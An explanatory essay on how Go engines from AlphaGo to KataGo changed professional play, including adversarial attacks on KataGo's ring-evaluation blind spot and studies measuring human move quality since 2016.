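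AlphaGo instead exchanged move 58 for Lee's reply at 59, and the white group died. Fan asks whether this was another critical blunder. He cites the program's data to say that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4" and that its win rate had barely changed. He still calls the choice foolish from the point of view of a human looking for the best move, and says that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game.

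The steady win rate doesn't show that the exchange was good. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high in game 4 after the mistake at move 79. If AlphaGo had found the continuation that the commentators saw, and had valued it as they did, its estimate should have risen before move 58 and fallen once the group was dead. The simplest explanation is that its estimate never assumed the group would live. AlphaGo would then have overlooked a much better move while judging the rest of the board fairly well.

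The dead stones did turn out to be useful. Two moves later AlphaGo played at a point at the bottom of the board where Black would previously have had a refutation. That refutation no longer worked, because it would now bring the dead white stones back to life. By move 68 AlphaGo had made a large profit at the bottom and built a strong wall, and its estimate of its winning chances had risen from 56% at move 26 to above 70%.

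Lee made the decisive mistake at move 79. He had a group in danger and could either extend it into the centre or retreat to make an eye, an enclosed empty point that helps a group survive. He retreated, and the centre and left became White's territory. Fan believes that Lee would normally have extended nine times out of ten, but that the unexpected gain from the dead group had made him feel superior. If so, AlphaGo's error helped to cause Lee's. AlphaGo evaluated the game as still uncertain if Lee had extended. Its estimated chance of winning was 76% at move 80, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144, and Lee resigned at move 280.

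Google's suggestion that the early move might have been creative was probably based more on AlphaGo's win and its reputation after game 2 than on the position. The commentators had already read out a better line, and AlphaGo's later win didn't make that line any worse. They were wrong only if they concluded from the dead group that AlphaGo was losing. The results of games 4 and 5 were poor guides to the quality of the most disputed moves, because Lee won game 4 with a wedge that probably doesn't work and AlphaGo won game 5 after needlessly losing a group.

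### KataGo's blind spot

Lee exposed AlphaGo's mistakes in Seoul by happening to reach positions that it misplayed. Later researchers deliberately searched for such positions in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Many professionals study with KataGo, and researchers use it to measure how well people play, so its errors can affect their judgements too.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first version beat KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too early, but a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The next version exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluated the board. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group of its opponent's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it.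 KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

More search helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attack. With 4,096 visits per move, meaning it examines about that many simulated lines before each move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

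KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it lost this way. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so anyone checking these games with KataGo would have seen a nearly certain win until just before the capture. In Seoul, by contrast, AlphaGo corrected its estimate with more than ninety moves left.

The attacking program was a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the study's lead author and a novice, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. KataGo can therefore beat top professionals and still lose to a program that loses to a beginner. In ordinary play, results rank Go players fairly reliably, so nobody would have predicted these losses from KataGo's results against strong opponents.

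Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game Pelrine also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

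Other programs had the same weakness. Pelrine used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, and other people used it against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A professional who compared several engines to catch one program's errors could have received the same wrong answer from all of them.

### Easy to check but hard to find

Players could have seen these errors without a computer. To judge whether the ring is in danger, a player counts the empty points next to it and compares them with those of the surrounding groups, as in any other race to capture. This takes far less reading than the wedge in game 4. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, note that the defence is easy to explain to beginners.

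People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did. This may be partly because players deferred to KataGo, since someone who sees a 99% estimate has little reason to count. The more important reason is probably that the positions hardly ever occur. Strong players don't normally let an opponent surround a small group so that they can surround the opponent in turn, and the strategy loses badly against anyone who anticipates it.

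The same rarity probably explains why KataGo never learned to evaluate these positions. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, discusses this in a comment on *Beyond the board*, an article about the later research. Races between large groups vary enormously with the size of each group, the empty points next to it and the eyes inside it. Ordinary races occur often enough in KataGo's games against itself for it to learn them well, but rings are rare, and what it learns from ordinary races doesn't transfer well enough. People seem to apply what they know about ordinary races to rings without difficulty, since the counting is the same.

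An opponent that was not trying to play well exposed the weakness. Professionals could have confirmed it by reading, but they had not found it that way, and it had not shown up in the results of millions of normal games.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with an encircled ring. The original attacking program soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

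Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and tried their own defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The table shows how often the strongest relevant attacker captured a ring and won. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the project's website.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
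|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The researchers trained different attackers for different lengths of time, so the rows do not measure KataGo's progress exactly. An increase from 47% to 65% may mean only that the later attacker was better. But every version in the table could still be beaten at search levels where it was far stronger than any human in normal play.

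Each repair worked well against the attacks KataGo had already met. After the nine rounds, the researchers' version rarely lost to any of the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker, which won 81% of games at 512 visits by forming a ring of a slightly different shape. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule that a beginner can follow.

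Search protected KataGo better against some attacks than others. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo's version used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. Wu describes this as a blind spot of only two or three moves, which is why extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes involving rings.

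The repairs have made KataGo harder for people to attack. Pelrine still beat the December 2023 network when it played with a single visit per move, but the project's website says the strategy is difficult for people to learn and needs more precision as KataGo searches more. A player who consults a recent KataGo with plenty of search is therefore unlikely to run into the problem by accident.

The researchers also tested whether the type of neural network caused the mistakes. The affected programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board through small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, estimates its strength as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and attackers beat it with rings too. The more likely cause is training by self-play,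 in which a program rarely meets an opponent that plays differently.

That result matters for KataGo in 2026 because its developers have since moved to transformers. KataGo's training site announced the first official version to support them on 29 July and said on 25 August that self-play training would switch to them shortly. The new networks are stronger and more efficient, but the earlier experiment gives no reason to expect the new design alone to remove the blind spot. The 2024 win rates don't apply to these networks, since nobody trained those attackers against them.

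A human also beat KataGo in July 2026, apparently without using encircled rings. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first of three games badly after an unexpected early move, then won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Shin started with two handicap stones. The match therefore gives some evidence of how far KataGo's normal play is ahead of the best human's, but little about whether the developers have repaired its blind spot.

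## Sixty online wins and the revision of Go openings

At the end of 2016 DeepMind tested a new version of AlphaGo on professionals without telling them what they were playing. On 29 December it began winning fast games on two Asian Go servers, Tygem and FoxGo, under the account names Magister and Master. Dou (2017), in *Is AlphaGo the Master?*, counts 30 straight wins on the first server and then 20 more on the second. The first 30 included four against Park Junghwan and two against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. By 4 January AlphaGo had won 60 games and lost none. One further game was recorded as a draw because Chen Yaoye's computer lost its connection after a few moves.

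### Guesses about Master

Master's opponents correctly suspected that a machine was playing through an ordinary player's account, the reverse of Kasparov's suspicion in 1997 that people were choosing a machine's moves. Dou writes that nearly everyone agreed Master was an engine but that they debated heatedly which one it was. Yu Bin, the head coach of China's national team, thought it was very likely a machine and possibly AlphaGo, according to SBS's *【人工智能】改良AlphaGo連挫世界棋王* (2017). Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that others suspected a rival Chinese or South Korean team. Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat Master.

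Chou Chun-hsun, who a year earlier had predicted that programs would reach the top level by 2017, tried mirror Go, a strategy of copying each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. He lost, giving Master its 51st win, and said afterwards that its superb opening had defeated his plan.

DeepMind's Demis Hassabis confirmed on 4 January that Master was AlphaGo. Gong (2017) reports in *Who's next?* that Ke studied the games and concluded that the computer had shown humans' thousand-year-old strategies to be "totally wrong". Gu had reportedly laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves nine months earlier. Morris (2017) reports in *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs* that Gu now wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players".

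Science and Technology Daily's *神秘棋手”再次炒热人工智能* (2017) reports the objections of Hu Yaoyu, a professional who thought it too early to say that engines would crush human players. Master had refused slow games, and apart from one game against the veteran Nie Weiping it had always played at 30 seconds a move or less, which favors a computer. Its opponents had also been too busy playing it to study how it chose its moves. Many players agreed with Hu, and they could point to Lee Sedol's one win, which had come in a slow game. Nie admired Master's strength but believed some opponents had been scared into losing, since they collapsed after little more than a hundred moves.

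These were fair objections to the size of the score. Rémi Coulom, who writes Go programs, agreed that fast games favor computers but told Scientific American that he expected slow games to have much the same result.

### Ke Jie's three losses

Ke played AlphaGo at a much slower pace in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. Expectations had changed since the Seoul match. Gu gave Ke a 10% chance of winning even one of the three games, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017). Ke lost the first game by half a point on 23 May and resigned the other two on 25 and 27 May.

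On move 7 of the first game, he played at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from two edges cross, and the spectators gasped. He said later that he was deliberately imitating AlphaGo to see how it would deal with its own strategy. Kierulf (2017), in *Moves to Unique Game*, compared the game with almost 90,000 professional games and found that it had already reached a new position on move 5, which only about 4% of them do.

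AlphaGo surprised Ke in turn on move 54, when it cut between his stones. He told reporters that the cut had shocked him because it would never happen in a game between humans. But within hours he had analysed the move and found it very good because one stone served two or more purposes, according to the American Go E-Journal. Having just lost the game may have made him more willing to study it.

Ke came closest to winning in the second game. DeepMind's team said AlphaGo's evaluations had matched his moves, and Hassabis posted during play that Ke was pushing the program to its limit. Ke said afterwards that he had felt his heart thumping. Once the clock forced both sides to play faster, AlphaGo simplified the position, which Michael Redmond called a bad sign for the human. Ke resigned after 155 moves.

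Nie arrived to commentate an hour into the third game and announced at move 38 that AlphaGo had already won. In Seoul, professionals had often been unable to tell who was ahead even much later in a game. Nie may have read the position well, but a prediction that AlphaGo would win was very likely to be right whatever the position.

Professionals did not always defer to AlphaGo. In an exhibition game on 26 May, Gu and one copy of the program played as partners against Lian Xiao and another copy. According to the game records page of CWI, a Dutch research institute, Gu refused when his AlphaGo partner first suggested resigning and agreed only when it suggested resigning again some moves later.

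### Why teachers forbade the corner invasion

Ke's seventh move is an example of the opening idea that changed most after the Master games. Players often start a corner with a stone on the star point, where the fourth lines cross. The stone helps them build outwards but leaves the corner open, so an opponent can take the corner by playing at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally towards the corner from the stone.

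Suppose White has a stone on the star point D4, in the lower left, and Black invades at C3. After eight moves, Black has a small group in the corner and White has a wall of stones outside it. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, mark the four moves with which the textbook sequence then ends:

1. Black plays D2, underneath White's stones.
2. White blocks at E2.
3. Black connects at C2 to prevent a cut.
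4. White plays F3, which protects the gap at E3, where Black could have cut.

Black has secured the corner and has the next move, while White has a wall with no weak points facing a nearly empty board. Teachers considered this a terrible trade for Black so early in the game, because White can use the wall to build territory or to attack whatever Black plays nearby. They accepted the invasion later, for example when White already had stones along both sides and Black had no good way to approach the corner from outside.

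AlphaGo's innovation was to leave out the last four moves. Black has the next move either way, but leaving them out denies White the stones at E2 and F3. White's wall therefore keeps its weak point, and Black can still make trouble along the bottom edge.

Black can leave the corner unfinished because White cannot kill it. Resigning in Sente's *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), an article on a Go strategy blog, goes through White's possible attacks and finds that Black lives against all of them with correct play. A move there by either side is therefore slow. Baker and Fan concede that the corner is slightly less secure than in the textbook version. But Black can either escape along the left side or finish the sequence later, and White cannot prevent both.

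The old objection to the invasion was right about the textbook sequence that teachers had in mind. According to *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* (Lin, 2017), professionals still thought in 2017 that the wall from this sequence was worth far more than the corner. Teachers mistakenly blamed the invasion for a loss that came from the last four moves of the sequence. Lin calls these moves a blind spot because everyone who had learned the joseki played them automatically.

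Teachers were strict about the rule. Xu Ying, a professional commentating on Ke's first game, said that no teacher would have let a child play at the 3-3 point so early. Yang Rong, a retired player who had captained Ke's team, told The World of Chinese that young players had all tried moves like AlphaGo's and their teachers had scolded them. The scolding probably seemed justified at the time, because a child who invaded and then played the textbook moves did get a bad position.

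Part of the objection still holds, because White is strong on the outside, though how much that is worth depends on the rest of the board. Players have also found better replies for White. According to Resigning in Sente, the old reply that leads to the position above has largely disappeared from high-level openings, since it leaves White with a modest wall and Black with the next move. White can instead keep the corner and let Black capture a stone outside, or give up the corner in return for both a wall and the next move. These exchanges are close enough in value that strong players choose between them based on the surrounding stones.

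### Whether professionals had overrated walls

Dropping four moves corrects a reading error that any professional could have found with an hour at a board. Li Zhe, a Chinese 6-dan, went further and questioned the wall's value. He argued that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base, the space along the edge where a group can make eyes, so the wall might become a weakness that the opponent can attack.

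Li Zhe tested this human explanation of AlphaGo's invasion in April 2017, when he invaded on move 7 against Li Xuanhao. He then placed a stone on the side where his opponent's wall needed room. By move 25, Lin writes, it was hard to say who was attacking whom, and the game favored Li Zhe.

AlphaGo's other novelties suggest that professionals had overrated walls in some positions, but not that corners are always better than walls. In a complicated joseki known as the Magic Sword, AlphaGo often let its opponent build a powerful wall and then approached it as if it were a weakness. Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo crawled six stones along the second line for only four points of territory, despite the Go proverb that the second line brings only defeat. But in another of their examples, AlphaGo let White have three corners and relied on its own influence across the board.

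### How the move spread among professionals

AlphaGo rarely played the early invasion in the Master series. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Redmond counts it in only two of the 60 games. Lin identifies them as game 23, in which AlphaGo invaded on move 19 against Kim Jiseok, and game 36, in which it invaded on move 29 against Gu Zihao. The World of Chinese wrongly says that Master played the invasion regularly.

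AlphaGo won 58 of the 60 games without the invasion, so the 60–0 score was almost no evidence for the move. Players presumably took it seriously because a program with that record had played it. The two games with the invasion showed them which moves to leave out.

Redmond also counted early invasions in about 40 of the 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself and DeepMind published later that year. Either player could invade in those games, so the count is hard to compare directly with the one from the Master games. If each side independently invaded with probability p, at least one would invade with probability 1 − (1 − p)². A rate of 40 in 50, or 0.8, gives p of about 0.55, compared with 2/60, or about 0.03, in the Master games. Either AlphaGo's play had changed to favor the move far more, or its human opponents had given it fewer good opportunities.

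The evidence for professionals is less exact but points to a rapid change. Lin writes that before 2017 only beginners invaded early under a lone star-point stone, and other players would undoubtedly have ridiculed the move. In April, Baker and Fan knew of at least one professional who had tried AlphaGo's version in an official game. By 20 May, according to Lin, numerous professionals were experimenting with it. A writer in the American Go E-Journal later reported that any professional tournament had many early invasions, and had seen Ke invade as early as move 3. The change extended beyond this move. *PGD* (2022), a study of a large collection of professional games, found that professionals' openings matched engines' choices much more often after 2016.

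Ke adopted the corner invasion fastest after Li Zhe's game. In the weeks before the Wuzhen match, he invaded in almost every official game and built up a winning streak. The streak was also weak evidence for the move, because the world's best player wins most of his games whatever he plays in the corner. The details of the games were more informative. Lee Donghoon, for instance, had to use move 45 to strengthen his own wall, which suggests that the wall was less useful than players had traditionally thought.

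These early adopters did not fully understand what they were playing. In one of these games, Ke and Li Qincheng both missed the right moment for a simple exchange, which Lin attributes to inexperience with the shape. Some players went to the opposite extreme and claimed that the traditional approach from outside was the real mistake. Others tried ignoring the invasion, and Lin's only comment was "Why not?" Zhou Ruiyang, a former world champion, felt that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore".

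### Games without a human opponent

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Wuzhen match and began publishing the 50 self-play games. Shi Yue, who had rated the October 2015 program well below the top players, said the self-play games were how he imagined "games from far in the future" (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo had played both sides at full-length time controls and could not be frightened, so Hu's and Nie's objections to the Master series did not apply.

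But a game record contains only the replies that were played. Someone who thought White had a better answer to the invasion could not test it against AlphaGo. The same limitation had left the most obvious reply to move 37 untested in Seoul.

Human commentators tried to explain AlphaGo's moves. DeepMind's *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on one of these games, explains an unusual move by playing out the natural reply and showing that this reply leaves Black with a badly placed stone. It then checks this with tewari, a traditional method of reordering the same moves to see whether any stone looks wasted. This gave professionals an explanation in terms they already used, though not necessarily the reason AlphaGo chose the move.

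DeepMind also released a teaching tool in December 2017 that showed AlphaGo's win probability for each move in a fixed collection of common openings. Players could now compare the invasion with its alternatives in those positions, but could not enter positions of their own.

### AlphaGo Zero and the human joseki

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned without human games, as did its successor AlphaZero. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver says that over 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that humans play. It later discarded some of them in favor of sequences that humans did not know, and professionals began to study the new sequences.

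On its way to superhuman strength, a program that had never seen a human game played many of the same sequences as humans. This counts against Ke's remark that human strategies were totally wrong, because those sequences must have been reasonable answers to real problems. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, find it reassuring that people had got things right up to a point.

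The joseki AlphaGo Zero abandoned were not necessarily bad, since an engine may drop a sequence that is only slightly worse than another. To measure the difference, players needed an engine they could run themselves.

### Engines that anyone could question

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but its papers contained enough detail for other programmers to rebuild it. According to *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a public engine first reached the level of the best humans in February 2017, when the program Leela received a major update. Its developer then released Leela Zero, which South Korea's national team used for training. KataGo came out in 2019.

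Access to open-source engines lagged behind their release because the first ones were hard to install. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how quickly access improved in a university Go course. In early 2019 the instructor demonstrated engine analysis on a single dedicated computer. A year later, students routinely had most of their games analysed, and by late 2020 the course's game server had analysis built in.

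People learned little from playing against such engines because they nearly always lost. In January 2018 even Ke lost in 77 moves to Fine Art, an engine from the Chinese company Tencent, despite receiving two handicap stones. The International Go Federation's *Two stones!* reports that Fine Art won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that month.

Engine analysis was far more useful because it let players test their own objections for the first time, instead of waiting for an opponent to raise them. A player who still thought the corner invasion gave away too much could set up the position, add the textbook moves, and see whether Black's win probability fell. The player could then try every white reply that seemed promising and follow the engine's answers until the objection held or failed, though the engine could still be wrong.

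The corner invasion was unusually well suited to learning from an engine. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that an engine helps most when a person could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. Here the key was to leave out four moves, and a player who sees that can explain it to a student in a minute. More often, they say, an engine chooses its moves by judging the whole board in a way that is hard to put into human terms.

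Players copied those moves too. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen saw players increasingly mimicking engines without understanding them, and suspected that this was a new version of the old dogma. They describe players who memorise long sequences that engines rate as fair. This works well until the opponent plays something else and they do not know how to continue.

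## Measured changes in professional Go since 2016

Since 2020, several research groups have used professional game records to study whether players have improved or are merely copying engines. They scored human moves with an engine, which let them compare games played decades apart. By this measure, professionals have improved since 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves, and memorised sequences explain only part of the improvement.

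### Seventy-one years of moves scored by KataGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from engines mainly in that part. KataGo chose its own move in each position, then estimated the player's win probability after its own move and after the human one. The score depends on the difference, in percentage points:

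quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a player a 52% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 49%, that move scores 97. KataGo simulated about 10,000 continuations for each human move, or 58 billion in all.

The researchers used each player's median score for each year so that a few blunders could not distort it. They then estimated how scores changed from year to year, adjusting for differences between players. The adjusted scores were nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, and rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

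Professionals may have learned something during the 66 years in which the yearly line stayed flat. The method adjusts for each player's own level, so it mostly detects changes within careers. If a new generation was stronger from the start, its players would have higher individual estimates, but the yearly line would not move. Professionals may also have replaced one fashion with another that KataGo rates about equally. The rise after 2016 is harder to dismiss, because it means the same players began to choose moves that KataGo rates more highly.

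### How much new moves contributed

Shin and colleagues also asked whether players had become more adventurous. They compared each game with all earlier games in their collection and found the first move at which its sequence differed from all of them. Their novelty score is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first differs on move 10 scores 50. The score tends to fall over time, because a growing collection leaves fewer early sequences untried, but it jumped after superhuman engines appeared.

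They then tested whether these new moves had improved more than other moves, using a regression that also adjusted for the player and the move number:

quality = 0.598 × after − 0.608 × new + 0.515 × (after × new) + adjustments

Here "after" is 1 for moves played after superhuman engines appeared and 0 otherwise, and "new" is 1 for a game's first new move and 0 otherwise. The product of the two, called the interaction, is 1 only for new moves in the later period. Taking ordinary moves before the engines as zero, the equation gives these averages:

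| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | 0.51 | 1.11 |

Professionals' new moves, meaning those that left known sequences, used to lose about 0.6 percentage points more than ordinary moves. That difference later fell to about 0.1 points. The interaction of 0.515 is how much more new moves improved than ordinary ones.

That extra improvement accounts for very little of the overall rise. Each game has only one first new move among the 60, so an extra 0.515 points on that move adds less than 0.01 points to the average, which rose by about 0.6. Novelty may have helped indirectly, if players who left old sequences early reached positions they could handle better. The regression doesn't test this, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

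Professionals now lose 0.6 percentage points less win probability per move than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the losses simply add up, the gain over that part of the game is about 18 points. This gain matters less in a game between humans, who can easily lose such a lead later.

### Tests against memorisation

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether players had simply memorised engine moves. In the first, they removed every human move that matched KataGo's top move, about 40% of the total. The remaining 60% improved after 2016 in much the same way, so copying KataGo's top moves cannot explain the whole rise. However, the 60% could still include other memorised moves, such as KataGo's second choice or the top move of another engine like Leela Zero.

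The second test covered moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games differ from every earlier game in the collection, so no one can have memorised the right move for the whole position. Scores rose for these moves as well as for the first 20. This is good evidence against memorised whole-board openings as the explanation, but weaker evidence against memorised joseki, because a player can use a learned corner sequence on move 30 of a game that nobody has played before.

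The most direct test of blind copying is how well players reply when an opponent first departs from KataGo's choices. A player who knew only the engine's main line would have no prepared reply. Shin and colleagues found that these replies had also improved. Some of the departures were presumably well-known alternatives that players had studied too, but probably not all of them were.

The last two tests examined whether players were copying their new moves from engines. New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to come earlier in the game, so players were not finding new moves only by copying KataGo. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between engines to their data and dated them just before superhuman engines appeared. If players had been copying these games, many of their new moves would no longer have counted as new. The trend hardly changed, although the added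 games can only be a small sample of what professionals see in private study.

The tests support Shin and colleagues' conclusion that memorisation cannot be the only explanation for the improvement, but they don't show how much of it came from memory and how much from better judgement.

### Watching AlphaGo and consulting an engine

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tried to separate the effect of seeing AlphaGo's games from the effect of being able to use an engine. It covered nearly 1.4 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. It measured the Human-AI Gap, which is the win probability a player loses by not choosing the engine's move, in this case Leela Zero's. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points and the median 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for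 much of the loss.

The gap hardly changed between AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. It then narrowed clearly, but almost entirely in moves 1 to 50. From move 51 to move 140, professionals after 2017 lost about as much per move as professionals before AlphaGo.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone and more once they could see an engine's "reasoning processes", meaning its candidate moves, expected continuations and win probabilities. These are not the kind of reasons that Roycroft's masters looked for in the endgame databases.

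The timing alone doesn't prove this. DeepMind published most of AlphaGo's games in 2017, so players had studied them for less than a year when Leela Zero appeared, and some of the later improvement may have been a delayed effect of that study. The researchers therefore used professionals doing South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison group. These players could enter a tournament at most once a month, and had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines.

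After October 2017, the gap fell by 0.28 percentage points more among players outside the army than among those serving (standard error 0.09). In the earlier period, when players could only study AlphaGo's games, the difference was 0.08 points (standard error 0.13), which could easily be chance. Professionals who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no significant decline, so army life by itself probably does not explain the result.

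This is good evidence that access to engines helped, but weaker evidence that watching AlphaGo did not. The two estimates differ by 0.20 points, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the estimates are independent. Soldiers were also cut off from other professionals, who were passing on what they had learned from engines, and this isolation mattered more in 2018 than in 2015.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) separately found much the same timing. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they analysed 749,190 moves and found that players made fewer and smaller errors after engines became public, with the largest gains among young players. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarise the results in *Computers and chess masters*: move quality was stable until early 2017, rose by just over half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at about two points above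 its earlier level in less than two years. Most of the gain therefore came after the first year of access, when engines were also getting better and easier to use.

The lack of progress after move 50 may reflect the fact that middle-game positions hardly ever recur. A player can study an opening with an engine and use it in a later game, but has to draw general principles from middle-game positions to benefit from studying them. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals since 2016 still make many large errors in the middle game. They counted moves that lost more than three points by KataGo's estimate while both sides still had at least a 10% chance of winning. Such errors were almost absent from the first 40 moves, but made up 5–10% of moves 80 to 150 and nearly 15% of moves 170 to 190. Fatigue and time pressure may explain part of the increase.

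### Convergence on fewer corner patterns

Professionals' corner play has become much more uniform. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. It defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner and counts 80,952 different patterns. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns in a year made up 8–13% of those played. The top four's share then rose to as much as 37%. The most popular pattern of the engine period, which almost nobody had played before, reached 18.7% alone.

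The researchers also added the squares of the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration in economics. If n patterns are equally common, the sum is 1/n. The measured sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if the number of equally common patterns had fallen from 200 to 20.

The strongest professionals converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Engines don't explain their moves, and Choi and colleagues suggest that top players are better able to understand them and work out how to continue. That is plausible, but top players may also study longer and have more to lose from an inferior opening. The convergence alone doesn't show whether they understand the patterns.

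Players now spend less time on these early patterns and more on later moves, according to the same study. If the extra time went to the middle game, the lack of progress after move 50 is more striking.

The change looks smaller when set against a longer history. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. Variety in these moves was lowest in 2012, before engines were useful to professionals, and rose moderately after AlphaGo. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon returned to its earlier level, and players had experimented far more in the 1930s.

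Beheim studied players' first two moves, which professionals still play on the same few points near the corners. Choi's team studied the moves that follow in each corner, where engines have changed play much more. Beheim also suggests another cause of uniformity, that players who once worked in many small communities now belong to a few large ones.

Shin and colleagues' finding that novelty grew is also compatible with players becoming more alike. Their measure compares the whole board with all earlier games. Players who all adopt the same few new corner patterns can still combine them in ways that no earlier game contains.

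*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) describes a replay of 300 years of human games in which an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human player more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017. According to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, Shin Jin-seo matches engines' choices more than 37% of the time. This figure is not comparable with the 40% agreement among professionals since 1950, which covers only the first 60 moves, where agreement is easier. The dig.watch article also reports that many players and fans find the uniform openings repetitive.

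### More unsettled boards since about 2008

Corner patterns and single-move scores give little idea of how players manage the board as a whole. Cerioli and colleagues measured this with the same kind of map that they drew for AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which links groups and contested areas. They give each link a strength:

w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × s

Here d is the distance between two areas, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in KataGo's predicted ownership of the two areas after a stone is added at a random point, and the average is over several such stones. The factor s adjusts for the empty points next to each group and the size of a contested area. Two areas therefore have a strong link if they are close together and their predicted ownership changes together.

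The researchers define tension as the largest eigenvalue of the table of links between areas of the board. Two areas joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w, three areas all linked to one another at that strength have a tension of 2w, and ten have a tension of 9w. When tension is high, a player can't settle one part of the board without affecting many others.

Average tension in professional games, summed over the first 200 moves, was fairly stable from 1980 until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has since stayed above its pre-2008 level. The sample runs to 2026, with about 150 games in each four-year period. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled at once than their predecessors did, and come close to Leela Zero in this respect.

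The title *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* overstates the evidence. Cerioli and colleagues connect the start of the rise after 2008 with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but top professionals had little to learn from those programs. Zen still took four handicap stones against Takemiya Masaki in 2012. Online play and the growth of international competition are at least equally plausible causes. The mix of tournaments and players in the sample may also have changed. The peak after 2016 fits the influence of engines much better than the earlier rise does.

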